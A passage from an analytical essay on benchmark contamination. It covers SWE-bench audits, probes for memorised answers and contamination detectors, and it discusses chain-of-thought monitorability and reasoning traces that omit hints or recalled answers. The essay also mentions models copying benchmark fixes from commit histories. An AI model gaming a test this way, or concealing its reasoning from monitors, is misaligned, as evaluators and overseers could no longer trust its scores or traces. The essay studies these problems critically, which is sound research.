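OpenAI takes the line as a sign that GPT-5.2 had information from Django's release notes. The notes for Django 4.1, from August 2022, do announce edit_only, but the published part of the trace doesn't mention the notes. The name had been public for about three years by then. *GSoC Task 6* (2019), a contributor's blog post, describes adding a parameter called edit_only, and the developers used the name repeatedly in the comments on Graham's request. The model could have learned the name from any of these pages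 without training on the benchmark or the developers' fix.

The trace also does not show whether the fix depended on this memory. The hidden tests accept only the name edit_only, but GPT-5.2 might have chosen it without remembering it, because the request contains the words "edit only". One way to check would be to give the task many times to a model whose training data predates the name. If that model also chose edit_only most of the time, GPT-5.2 would not have needed to remember it.

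A researcher could also test whether the written line mattered by replacing edit_only with can_add in the trace, letting the model continue, and checking which name appeared in the code. If the model went back to edit_only, the fix did not depend on that line, though it could still depend on the stored fact. OpenAI reports neither experiment and shows only four sentences of the trace.

### Questioning models about the fixes

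OpenAI looked for contamination more broadly by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 received each task's ID, description and tests, along with the developers' fix. It had up to 15 turns, in which it could change its question, the model's general instructions and the opening words of the model's reply.

After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new detail about the task the reply contained and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 had access to the answers and might reveal them, so another judge checked the strong cases for leaks. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published, one for each model.

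Gemini's example is the hardest to explain without memory. Given only the ID of a Django task, it produced the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the right line numbers. The ID contains the number of the pull request, the public page where developers proposed and discussed the fix, so Gemini might have learned to connect the number with the fix from that page rather than from the benchmark.

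Claude quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it, word for word, from a task in the astronomy library Astropy. The developers' fix deleted those lines, so a model solving the task in the normal way would find them in the files it receives. The recitation shows that Claude had memorised some of Astropy's code, but it is weaker evidence that Claude had memorised the fix.

### The Django authentication fix

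The GPT-5.2 example concerns the part of Django that checks a username and password when someone logs in. GPT-5 gave GPT-5.2 the task's ID and the end of its title, about something that should not query the database when the username is None (Python's value for "missing"). GPT-5.2 correctly completed the title and named the file and the method. It then wrote a patch, which it described as approximate and from memory.

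The table compares the order of the steps in the developers' version and in GPT-5.2's.

| Code | What it does | Developers' version | GPT-5.2's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if username is None:` `username = kwargs.get(UserModel.USERNAME_FIELD)` | Fills in a missing username from another field, such as an email address | First | Third |
| `if username is None or password is None:` `return` | Stops if either is still missing | Second | First |
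| `user = UserModel._default_manager.get_by_natural_key(username)` | Looks up the user in the database | Third | Fourth |
| `UserModel = get_user_model()` | Finds out which kind of user account the site has | Outside the method | Second |

The condition in the second row matches the real fix word for word. It includes the check for a missing password, which was not in GPT-5's hint. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 produced the exact patch, but the model put the condition in a different place, which changes what the program does.

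Suppose a site identifies people by email address, and its code passes on Ana's address and password without a username. The developers' version copies the address into the username before it reaches the condition, so nothing is missing and the login continues. GPT-5.2's version reaches the condition while the username is still missing and stops there, so Ana cannot log in. If the benchmark's tests cover this kind of login, the patch would fail them.

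GPT-5.2 got other details wrong too. It put the line that identifies the type of account inside the method, but in Django's source code that line is near the top of the file. The patch's header places the change at line 1 instead of line 39 and accounts for only one new line, although the patch adds two.

GPT-5.2 most likely remembered the condition and reconstructed the code around it from general knowledge of Django. Huang and colleagues similarly suggested that a model may memorise only some tokens of a passage and produce the others with its ordinary language ability. The model could have reconstructed part of the condition too, since anyone told to avoid a database query when the username is missing might write an early exit. The check on the password is therefore the best sign of memory.

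The correct condition was also in the original bug report, *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, where Augustin suggested the exact two lines and showed where they belong. A model solving the task normally could copy them from the description and do better than by relying on the memory that GPT-5 recovered. Such reports are not rare. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study by Aleithan and others of 251 patches that a GPT-4 system wrote for SWE-bench tasks. In 32.67% of these cases, the report already contained the complete solution.

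### Why recovered knowledge does not show use

Like the prefix test, questioning can show that a model has stored a fix, but not that it uses the fix when solving the task. GPT-5 asked directly for remembered details and adapted its approach over many turns, so a model may have recalled a fix only in response to prompts it would never receive during the benchmark.

Comparing a model's normal solution with the developers' fix doesn't solve the problem either. *BenchChecker* points out that a model can arrive at a similar patch from the bug report, or remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently.

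OpenAI says that every model it tested could reproduce the fix or exact details of the description for certain tasks, but it doesn't say how many. It also gives no figures for its claim that models are more likely to succeed on tasks they saw in training. The models it questioned did not use extended reasoning, so their results may not carry over to the version of GPT-5.2 that wrote the edit_only line.

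### Naming the faulty file

A comparison with tasks that a model is less likely to have seen would make the evidence stronger. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only a project's name and a bug report, with no code or list of files. The models had to name a file that the developers changed to fix the bug. These are the results for the two best models:

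| Source of the bug reports | o3 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 73% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 71% |
| Newer reports from the same projects | 59% | 56% |
| Other popular Python projects | 55% | 56% |

About a quarter of the reports contained the file's path, both in SWE-bench Verified and in the outside projects. On reports without paths or import statements, o3's accuracy was still 70% for Verified and 47% for the outside projects. Some models must therefore contain a good deal of information about these projects before they are given any code.

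Liang and colleagues infer that models memorised both particular tasks and the 12 projects. The evidence that they memorised the projects is weak. Newer reports from those projects were about as hard as reports from other projects, and four of the ten models did worse on the newer reports. Models that knew the 12 projects unusually well should have kept an advantage on these reports.

The difference between old and new reports is better evidence of exposure to particular tasks, but it could have other causes. Engineers chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which make it easier to guess the file. Developers may also have added or moved files since the models' training, which would make newer reports harder even for a model that had memorised no fixes.

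A model can also know which file to change without knowing the fix. File names often describe what the code does, so a model that has learned a project's layout can match the bug report to a likely name. Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, trained two versions of a model to choose the faulty file from a list, one with a preview of the code and one without. The version with the preview ranked a correct file first 57.0% of the time, and the version without it did so 55.7% of the time. When the researchers replaced the file names with meaningless codes, the figures fell to 39.7% and 0.3%. The models in the earlier test had no list to choose from, so they needed some memory of the project's files, but they may not have needed any memory of the bug.

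Liang and colleagues also tested whether eight models could recall the fixes themselves, by giving them the code just before each change and checking whether they could continue it. The share of Verified tasks with at least one exactly matching change ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude Opus 4. This resembles the prefix test, but a change can be as short as a single line, and they don't report how often models match newer fixes by guessing, so some of the matches may be predictable code.

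### Disguising the project

A test that changes how a project looks comes closer to measuring dependence. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the Verified projects while keeping the same bugs and behaviour. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug. Django's QuerySet, for instance, might become LedgerSuite.

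| Model | Original | Only names changed | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | – | 42.3% |

Rewording the reports alone did not change the two GPT models' scores and lowered the DeepSeek model's score by two points. The unfamiliar names had the largest effect. Over 80% of the models' additional steps were spent exploring the project, and in one Django task the model needed 217 steps instead of 37 but submitted the same fix. Familiarity seems to have helped the model find where to make the fix rather than write it.

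New names could make any project harder to understand, so the researchers repeated the test on 110 tasks from after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% with and without the disguise. This suggests that familiarity explains the loss on Verified, but the model solved only 19 of the newer tasks, so a proportional loss would have been four or five tasks, which chance could hide. The experiment also measures familiarity with a whole project. A developer who had worked with Django for years might be slower after the same changes without having memorised any fixes.

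*BenchChecker* estimates the effect of exposure to the fixes by removing tasks whose fixes were probably in the training data. On medium-difficulty tasks, the success rates of the ten best systems fell by more than a fifth. The reduction shrank from 40% for systems from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025. The remaining tasks may be harder for other reasons, such as unusual code that developers later rewrote. Liang and colleagues found that newer Claude models reproduced more of the fixes. Together with the shrinking reduction, this could mean that newer models store more of the answers but depend on them less.

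### Flawed tests and SWE-bench Pro

Flawed tests make it hard to tell how much of a model's score on Verified comes from memory. If no model could solve the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. Near that limit, a model can gain a few points by remembering the names the tests require, by guessing them or by solving more of the fair tasks, and the total score doesn't distinguish these. A model that writes a correct fix with the wrong name fails, so the flaws also make models without the relevant memory look worse than they are.

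OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer tasks. Using its questioning method, OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of Pro's 731 public tasks, estimated that about 30% were broken. An automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers identified 249.

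Some of these tests again required unstated details, and some descriptions omitted requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. Other tests let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A model that does this can match the developers' fix word for word without having memorised any of it. To rule out copying, an investigator would have to check which files the model opened and which commands it ran.

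## Memorised answers that a reasoning trace does not show

In the remark about edit_only, a reasoning trace revealed a stored fact. But a model can also write out a full solution that gives no sign that it had the answer stored. The solution may be sound, since a model that can solve a problem can write out the steps whether or not it already has the answer. Researchers looking for stored answers have therefore tried having models answer without reasoning.

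### Answering without reasoning

In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) use a method they call the Zero-CoT (chain-of-thought) Probe. Unlike the probes that read internal states, it needs only the model's output. With an open model, the researchers write the start of the reply themselves ("The final answer is:" and the start of a box), so the model has to fill in the answer immediately.

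A correct answer could then come from memory, but the model could also have done the calculation in its internal states. To separate the two, Lan and colleagues ask an equivalent question with other numbers. One of their examples is about a stack of books:

| Version | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Jack's stack of 6 books is 12 inches thick, and 80 pages make an inch. How many pages does each book have on average? | 12 × 80 / 6 = 160 |
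| Reworded | The same numbers, but about Maria's pile of tomes | 160 |
| Changed numbers | Emily's stack of 5 notebooks is 15 inches thick, and 90 pages make an inch | 15 × 90 / 5 = 270 |

A memorised answer of 160 helps with the question about Jack's books and perhaps with the one about Maria's, but it is wrong for the one about Emily's. Being able to calculate without writing anything down should help about equally with all three. Higher accuracy on the original questions than on the changed ones therefore suggests that the model has memorised answers.

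This only works if the changed questions are as hard as the originals. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote them, with instructions to keep the numbers about the same size, and two other models had to confirm each new answer. Five students then checked 100 changed questions from each of GSM8K and MATH. They found 99 correct in each set, and rated 93 from GSM8K and 94 from MATH equal in difficulty to the originals. But the students may have judged how hard the questions are to solve with working, which isn't quite the same as how hard they are to answer in one step.

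### Tests on known training questions

Lan and colleagues tried the method on two 7-billion-parameter mathematics models, Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-Math. They used questions from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, which the developers of both models say they used in training. For comparison, they used GSM1K, a test that came out after the models were trained. The table shows accuracy without reasoning.

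| Model and questions | Original | Reworded | Changed numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K | 23.3% | – | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | 16.0% | – | 18.3% |

Qwen2.5-Math scored 18 points higher on the original MATH questions than on the changed ones. Rewording removed about a third of this advantage, so the memory depends partly on exact wording but mostly on the content and numbers. On GSM1K the difference was about one point.

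GSM1K consists of school problems, so it doesn't show what difference to expect on unfamiliar questions as hard as those in MATH. Another experiment measured this difference using Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math on reworded versions of half the problems, then trained it with reinforcement learning. On 1,000 questions from that half, the model scored 26.7% on the originals and 16.7% when the numbers were changed. On the held-out half, the two scores did not differ significantly.

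When Lan and colleagues let Qwen2.5-Math reason normally, the sign of memorisation disappeared. The model scored 95.8% on the original GSM8K training questions and 96.2% on the changed ones. Lan and colleagues say, correctly, that reasoning masks the memorisation, but the result also suggests that the model doesn't need its stored answers, since it did just as well on questions whose answers it could not have stored. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for memory to help, so a harder test might give a different result. The Zero-CoT Probe is good evidence that a model has stored answers and uses them when it has to reply immediately, but it doesn't show that the model uses them when it is free to work the problem out.

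The results on MATH-500, whose questions come from MATH's test set, are more ambiguous. Qwen2.5-Math could recite the rest of many of these questions in Wu and colleagues' completion test. But without reasoning, it answered 34.0% of the originals and 32.4% of the changed versions correctly, a difference of eight questions in 500. The only clear difference was in the average probability it gave the first token of the correct answer, which was 0.36 on the originals and 0.27 on the changed versions. The model therefore seems to remember something of the answers, but usually too little to change what it writes. This fits the suspicion that the completion test detected memorised questions more than memorised answers.

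### What the confidence score means

Lan and colleagues convert each difference into a score called Contamination Confidence. They start with a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the model were really no better on the originals. For right and wrong answers, they get it from a test that counts only the pairs in which the model solved one version and failed the other. If p is below about 0.37, they calculate

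B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

confidence = B / (B + 1)

For p = 0.01, ln p is −4.605, so B = 1 / (2.718 × 0.01 × 4.605) = 7.99. The confidence is then 7.99 / 8.99, or about 0.89. For a larger p, B is set to 1, which gives the minimum score of 0.5.

The figure of 0.89 is an upper limit on the probability of a real difference in accuracy, because B is an upper limit on how strongly such a p-value can favour a real difference over none. That difference could have a cause other than contamination, such as changed numbers that are slightly harder to work with, so 0.89 is not the probability that the benchmark is contaminated. The formula also assumes that contamination was as likely as not before the test. If only one benchmark in ten were contaminated, the odds of a real difference after the test would be at most 7.99 × 1/9 = 0.89 to 1, a probability of 47%.

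The size of the difference in accuracy is a better guide to how severe the contamination is than the score, which the researchers also present as a measure of severity. In the Omni-MATH experiment, the score rose with the number of questions even though the difference barely changed. Accuracies of 28% and 18% gave a score of 0.58 with 50 questions and 0.79 with 100, and almost the same ten-point difference gave 1.00 with 1,000 questions.

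### From a benchmark to a single answer

Strong evidence that a model has memorised part of a benchmark does little to show whether it memorised any particular answer. Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math correctly answered about 49 of 100 original MATH questions and about 31 of 100 changed ones. If the score on the changed questions shows what the model can do without stored answers, then about 18 of the 49 correct answers depended on memory, but we can't tell which 18 from the totals.

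A model that gets a third of its answers right will often solve one version of a question and fail another by chance, even if it has memorised neither. Selecting the questions it got right only in their original form would therefore not reliably identify memorised answers. Asking many changed versions of the same question would be better. If a model always gave 160 for Jack's books but solved only two of 40 other versions, a stored answer would be the most likely explanation. Lan and colleagues compared each original with one changed version, which is enough to judge a benchmark but not an individual answer.

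The figure of 18 counts only the answers for which the model depended on memory. The model may also have retrieved some of the other 31 from memory, even though it could have calculated them.

### Closed models

Outsiders often cannot write the beginning of a commercial model's reply, so Lan and colleagues instead told GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 to give only the final answer in a box. Both models complied in at least 92.8% of cases. Their replies averaged 10 to 19 characters, and no hidden reasoning tokens were reported. On MATH-500, GPT-4o scored 38.0% on the original questions and 32.9% on the changed ones, a confidence of 0.98. GPT-5.1 scored 39.6% and 37.6%, a confidence of 0.55. The researchers say they have no independent evidence of what caused the difference between the models, and they make no claim about GPT-5.1's training data.

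They warn that such instructions may work less well on future models, which companies increasingly optimise to reason step by step. An investigator also has to trust the company's count of reasoning tokens, because a short reply could follow a long hidden trace.

### Computation without a trace

Some researchers interpret correct answers given without a reasoning trace mainly as evidence of silent computation. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning traces from its R1 model. The researchers gave the models 250 GSM8K questions in 11 languages, cut off the traces at various points and made the models answer. In English and several other widely used languages, the largest model got about 20% right in one attempt with no trace. Many other correct answers came after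 partial traces that did not yet contain the answer.

This early success mostly disappeared on questions from the AIME competition. Averaged over all the cut-off points, the largest model's accuracy in English was 0.75 on the GSM8K school problems and 0.18 on AIME. This gap would be expected if the model were computing silently, because short calculations are easier to do that way. But memory could produce the same gap, because GSM8K is older and more widely copied than the 2024 and 2025 AIME questions in the study.

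To test for memory, Liu and colleagues took the questions that a model had solved without a trace in at least one of ten attempts. They changed one number in each so that the answer should change, then checked whether the model still gave the old answer. In English, the largest model gave the old answer to 32% of questions when it answered without a trace and to 20% when it could reason. These figures are upper limits on memorisation, because about one in ten of the edited questions still had the same answer, and because allowing ten attempts makes an accidental match more likely.

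Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recalculate, and their result suggests that simple recall explains only a minority of the answers. The test may still underestimate recall, because a model could retrieve the stored answer for the original numbers, do something else when a number is unfamiliar, and still pass. They also point out that the model usually stayed correct when they reworded a question, 81% of the time in English. This is weak evidence against memory, since Lan and colleagues found that much of the benefit of stored answers remains after rewording.

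For a single answer, though, this test can be more informative than a drop in accuracy. If a model gives 160 for the question about Emily's notebooks when the correct answer is 270, a stored answer would explain the error, but an ordinary slip probably would not.

Reasoning without a trace is likely to become more common. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without a trace when the pretrained model they are built on has a lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text better. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link between perplexity and reasoning without a trace, and argues that all leading companies should publish how strong it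 is in their models.

A correct answer without a trace is therefore weaker evidence of memory in a newer model than in an older one. Comparing original and changed questions accounts for this, because silent computation raises accuracy on both. But the comparison becomes less sensitive as silent computation improves. If a model can solve 95% of the changed questions silently, stored answers can raise its accuracy on the original questions by at most five percentage points.

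### Detectors on reasoning models

Contamination detectors are harder to apply to reasoning models. Outsiders usually have the benchmark's questions and answers but not the traces the developer used for training, so they have to score traces the model writes itself. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors under these conditions in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*.

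They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary reasoning data mixed with half the questions from each of six benchmarks, along with solutions written by a stronger model. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning (GRPO). At each stage they measured how well the detectors distinguished the half used in training from the other half, averaging each detector's score over eight responses per question. The table gives the average AUROC for the best detector, LiRA, which compares the model with a reference model, and for one that uses only the model's loss.

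| Training after the contaminated fine-tuning | LiRA | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning on other questions | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Reinforcement learning that included the trained half | 0.75 | 0.59 |

After reinforcement learning on other questions, the model averaged 45.6% on the benchmarks, while a model that had never trained on them averaged 40.5% after the same training, so the first model had not simply forgotten the benchmark questions. After a longer run of 156 steps, still short for a reasoning model, the loss-based detectors performed close to chance.

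Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in the loss-based detector's AUROC to GRPO's clipping rule, which may also explain the gains from random rewards. The AUROC fell to 0.61 with clipping but only to 0.73 without it. For another training method, which learns only from correct responses, it was 0.58 with clipping and 0.74 without.

They also offer a mathematical explanation. Correct responses to unfamiliar questions vary more in probability, so clipping stops more of the unusual ones from influencing training. The model then learns mainly from the more typical responses, and its loss on unfamiliar questions falls towards its loss on familiar ones. The derivation assumes that the reinforcement learning uses both halves of the benchmark, but the detectors also got worse when it used neither half, so the experiments are better evidence than the theory.

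Detection was even harder when contamination was the last stage of training. The researchers fine-tuned four existing reasoning models on half the benchmark questions, again with full solutions. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but the best detector averaged only about 0.60 across the four models, and most detectors were near 0.5. The fine-tuning had raised the probability of responses to the unseen questions about as much as it had for the trained ones.

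Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned knowledge and ways of reasoning that carry over to similar questions, rather than memorising particular traces. If so, the detectors' finding of little memorisation was partly correct. Comparing the models' benchmark scores with those of other models could still be misleading, because training on a benchmark's own questions gives a model an advantage even if it learns from them in a general way.

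The Zero-CoT Probe may cope better with this kind of training, since it detected the planted Omni-MATH questions after both fine-tuning and GRPO. It also handles reworded training data better than the loss-based method that Lan and colleagues tried on Qwen2.5-Math. That method's threshold for contamination is 0.85, and MATH scored 0.73 in its original wording and 0.19 when reworded. But the two studies used different models and benchmarks, so it is unclear how well the probe would work on the models Wang and colleagues trained.

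### Scoring each token of a trace

A step in a trace can also contain recalled material, as in the sheep problem, where the written steps did not show how the model got its total. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced STIM, a method that gives every token in a trace a memorisation score. STIM requires searchable training data, and the main tests used the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2.

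For each token, STIM takes the model's 20 most probable candidates and calculates the rank correlation between their probabilities and their frequencies in the training data.

Suppose the trace has reached "appearing" and there are only three candidates:

| Next token | Model's probability | Times it follows "appearing" in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 900 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 400 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 700 |

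The ranks are 1, 2 and 3 by probability but 1, 3 and 2 by frequency, which gives a correlation of 0.5. This correlation is the local score, based on the words just before the token. STIM also calculates two similar scores. One uses how often each candidate occurs with the five most influential words in the question, and the other uses how often it occurs with the five most influential words in the model's earlier output. STIM takes the source with the highest of the three scores as the main source of memorisation.

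Li and colleagues applied STIM to four tasks, including GSM8K, counting fruit in a list and capitalising book titles. They also made less familiar versions of the tasks, for example with longer numbers or numbers in binary. On GSM8K, these changes lowered the model's accuracy from 82.0% to 25.6%. For each version of each task, they sampled 200 wrong answers, used a separate model to find the first faulty step in each, and had GPT-4o mark the wrong tokens in that step.

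The highest-scoring token was wrong in 45.5% of the faulty steps in the GSM8K task, compared with 15.8% for a randomly chosen token. Across all four tasks, the figures were 31.2% and 14.2%. The local score was the highest for 67% of wrong tokens on the original GSM8K questions and 47% on the less familiar versions.

STIM helps somewhat in finding mistakes, but it does not measure memorisation of information from particular training examples. A high score means that the model prefers tokens that are common in similar contexts. Any good language model does this much of the time, because common continuations are often correct. Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones in the familiar versions of the tasks, but lower scores in the unfamiliar versions.

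One of the paper's examples shows how a score can mislead. The model had to count how often "pitanga" occurs in a list of nine fruits, where it occurs six times. It wrote "appearing 5 times", and STIM gave the "5" a local score of 0.81 because "appearing 5" is a common phrase. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that a frequent pattern replaced counting. But the model had gone through the list one item at a time, added a tenth item that did not exist, and placed the fruit at five positions (1, 2, 5, 7 and 10), so the wrong total may have come from these mistakes.

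### Hints that traces leave out

Measuring how often traces leave out memorised answers would require knowing which answers came from memory. Experiments on omissions have instead used hints, which the researcher controls. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the options. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested option, the model's trace in most cases did not acknowledge the hint.

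These experiments show that a trace can omit something that changed the answer. The rate of omission probably doesn't carry over to memorised training data, because a hint is text in the prompt, whereas memorised information is spread through the weights. The model can quote or refer to a hint, and the researcher can delete it and see whether the answer changes. Removing memorised information would require retraining or intervening inside the model.

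A model may also be unable to tell that an answer came from its training data. Claude 3.5 Haiku could not describe how it had just added 36 and 59. Traces could therefore omit memories more often than hints, which the model is able to report, but the experiments don't measure this.

Incomplete traces can still be useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading them can be far more effective for detecting misbehaviour than looking only at a model's actions and final outputs. How useful a trace is as evidence also depends on how the developer trained the model.

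### How training changes what traces mention

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper on using reasoning traces for safety, warned that rewarding or penalising written reasoning during training might make the reasoning reflect a model's decisions less faithfully. It added that training on final outputs alone could also put some pressure on the reasoning, because a model often uses some of the same weights to produce both.

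Grading the reasoning does not always have a visible effect. OpenAI accidentally graded written reasoning while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, but its analyses found no clear sign that the traces revealed less. The company could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects enough pressure of this kind to make traces less informative. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found this evidence largely reassuring and says it removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

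A developer can also change traces without grading them. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning contains. They treat this ability as an imperfect indicator of how hard a model is to monitor.

None of this work measured mentions of memorised data, but training could affect those too. Suppose a developer tried to discourage recall by penalising a model for writing that a problem looks familiar. The model might stop writing this but still use what it had memorised. Investigators would then lose evidence like the edit_only line, and the absence of such lines would be even weaker evidence against recall than it is now.

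Training can also make traces more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that carries more information about their final output. This made traces easier to monitor, both in three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less revealing and in models without that problem. But the reward may not be specific enough to reveal memorised answers. A trace that derives 160 step by step is highly informative about the answer 160, even if the model had already memorised it.

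## Explaining a decision that rests on memorised examples

Most of the cases so far concern whether an answer came from memory. Even when an investigator knows that a model gave an answer because a similar training example carried the same label, it isn't obvious what a good explanation would include. The investigator could name the example, but the person asking may want a reason to think the answer is right, and the example may not provide one.

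### A classifier trained on random labels

Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which they had planted wrong labels, so they know the source when the classifier repeats one. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and gave 10% of the training images a random label. Neither the image nor the rest of the data helps to predict a random label, so the model can reliably reproduce it only by memorising it.

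The trained model gave the random label for 81.6% of these images and the true label for 10.5%. The researchers then removed low-curvature components from the weights of two layers, much as they did in OLMo 2. The edited model gave the random label for 3.5% of the images and the true label for 66.5%. It classified 71.7% of new images correctly, so it treated most of the mislabelled images much like unseen ones. The photographs evidently contained enough information for the right answer, but the memorised label had overridden it.

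This case is less uncertain than the others. Exposure is certain, and the model could not reproduce so many random labels without having stored them. Dependence is nearly certain too. Nobody retrained the model without these images, but if they had, nothing would have led it to favour the random label over hundreds of other wrong ones.

A common way to explain an image classifier's answer is a heat map, which highlights the parts of the image that affected the answer most. Merullo and colleagues did not make heat maps for the mislabelled images, so the following argument uses a hypothetical example. A photograph of a beagle might have received the random label "teapot", and the heat map for the model's "teapot" answer might highlight the dog's red collar. If the model answers "beagle" when the collar is covered, the map is correct, since the "teapot" answer did depend on the collar. But the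 collar only helped the model recognise this particular photograph. Nothing in the picture, including the collar, is evidence of a teapot, because the label was chosen at random.

A heat map is meant only to show what affected the model's answer, but people usually also want it to justify the answer. It can do both for an ordinary photograph of a teapot. If the map highlights the spout, the viewer learns what the model responded to and also sees a good reason for the label. But the map doesn't distinguish a spout that is evidence for the label from a collar that only identifies a memorised photograph. Viewers can tell the difference for teapots and beagles from general knowledge, but they may not be able to for a medical scan or a loan application. A highlighted detail may then look like a reason when it only identifies the record.

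### Why an accurate model may need to memorise

Random labels are an artificial case. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that training a model not to memorise, as a developer might do to avoid the problem, can make it less accurate. Feldman's definition of memorisation resembles counterfactual memorisation, but it uses how likely the model is to give an example its training label rather than how well it predicts the words of a text.

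Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised if the difference is above a fixed value, such as 0.5. For the mislabelled images, the difference would average about 0.8 if a model trained without them matched their random labels only by chance.

Real data contains many rare kinds of example. Photographs of birds, for instance, include common species in ordinary poses and many unusual combinations of species, angle and background. Many of these rare kinds will appear exactly once in a training set. If the rest of the data doesn't reveal the label of such an example, the model can label it correctly only by memorising it. Whether memorising it is worthwhile depends on how often the same kind will turn up again, and a single example doesn't show that.

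Suppose a developer has 10,000 training photographs. Common kinds make up 89% of all photographs, and the rest belong to two groups:

| Group | Number of kinds | Frequency of each kind | Kinds with exactly one training photo | Share of new photos from those kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 368 | 3.68% |
| Extremely rare | 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | about 100 | 0.001% |

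The training set therefore contains about 468 one-off photographs from these groups. If memorising one photograph makes the model right about every photograph of that kind, memorising the 368 unusual ones adds up to 3.68 percentage points of accuracy. Memorising the other 100 adds almost nothing. But the learning algorithm cannot distinguish the useful photographs from the rest, because each of the 468 resembles nothing else in the training set, so it has to memorise them all to get the benefit of the useful ones.

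Feldman turns this into a lower limit on a model's error:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × expected number of one-off training examples the model gets wrong

Here τ is the average frequency of a kind that appears exactly once in the training set. In the example above, it is 0.0368 / 468, or about 0.8 in 10,000. Feldman's example has 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, and the nth most common kind is 1/n as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind. A model that fails to fit them loses about seven percentage points of accuracy, which is a large loss given that the best achievable error with ten equally common labels is about 15%.

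By the same reasoning, a model may have to memorise some wrong labels. If a one-off example is mislabelled, the algorithm has nothing to check the label against, and the given label may still be the best guess. If a mislabelled example is of a common kind, the other examples reveal the right label, and memorising the wrong one can do harm. Most of the mislabelled ImageNet photographs were probably of this second sort. Removing the low-curvature components raised that classifier's accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%, so the memorised labels, or the weights that held them, had on balance lowered its accuracy. The random-label experiment shows clearly what a memorised answer looks like, but it is not an example of the useful memorisation Feldman describes.

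A test of the theory has to show both that models memorise rare examples and that they become less accurate on new examples when they don't. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang confirmed the theory for image classification. Zheng and Jiang's *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test it on language tasks, and the survey counts the results as further support. Zheng and Jiang measured memorisation with influence functions, so their evidence depends partly on how well those estimates work. The survey also cautions that the settings in which theorists have proved memorisation necessary may not resemble typical datasets.

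### When the reason is one record

If Feldman is right, some correct answers don't come from a general rule that an explanation could state. A model may label a strange photograph "bird" only because one similar training photograph had that label. In that case, saying that the model responded to feathers and a beak would be more satisfying but false. An accurate explanation would identify the training photograph and describe how the new one resembles it.

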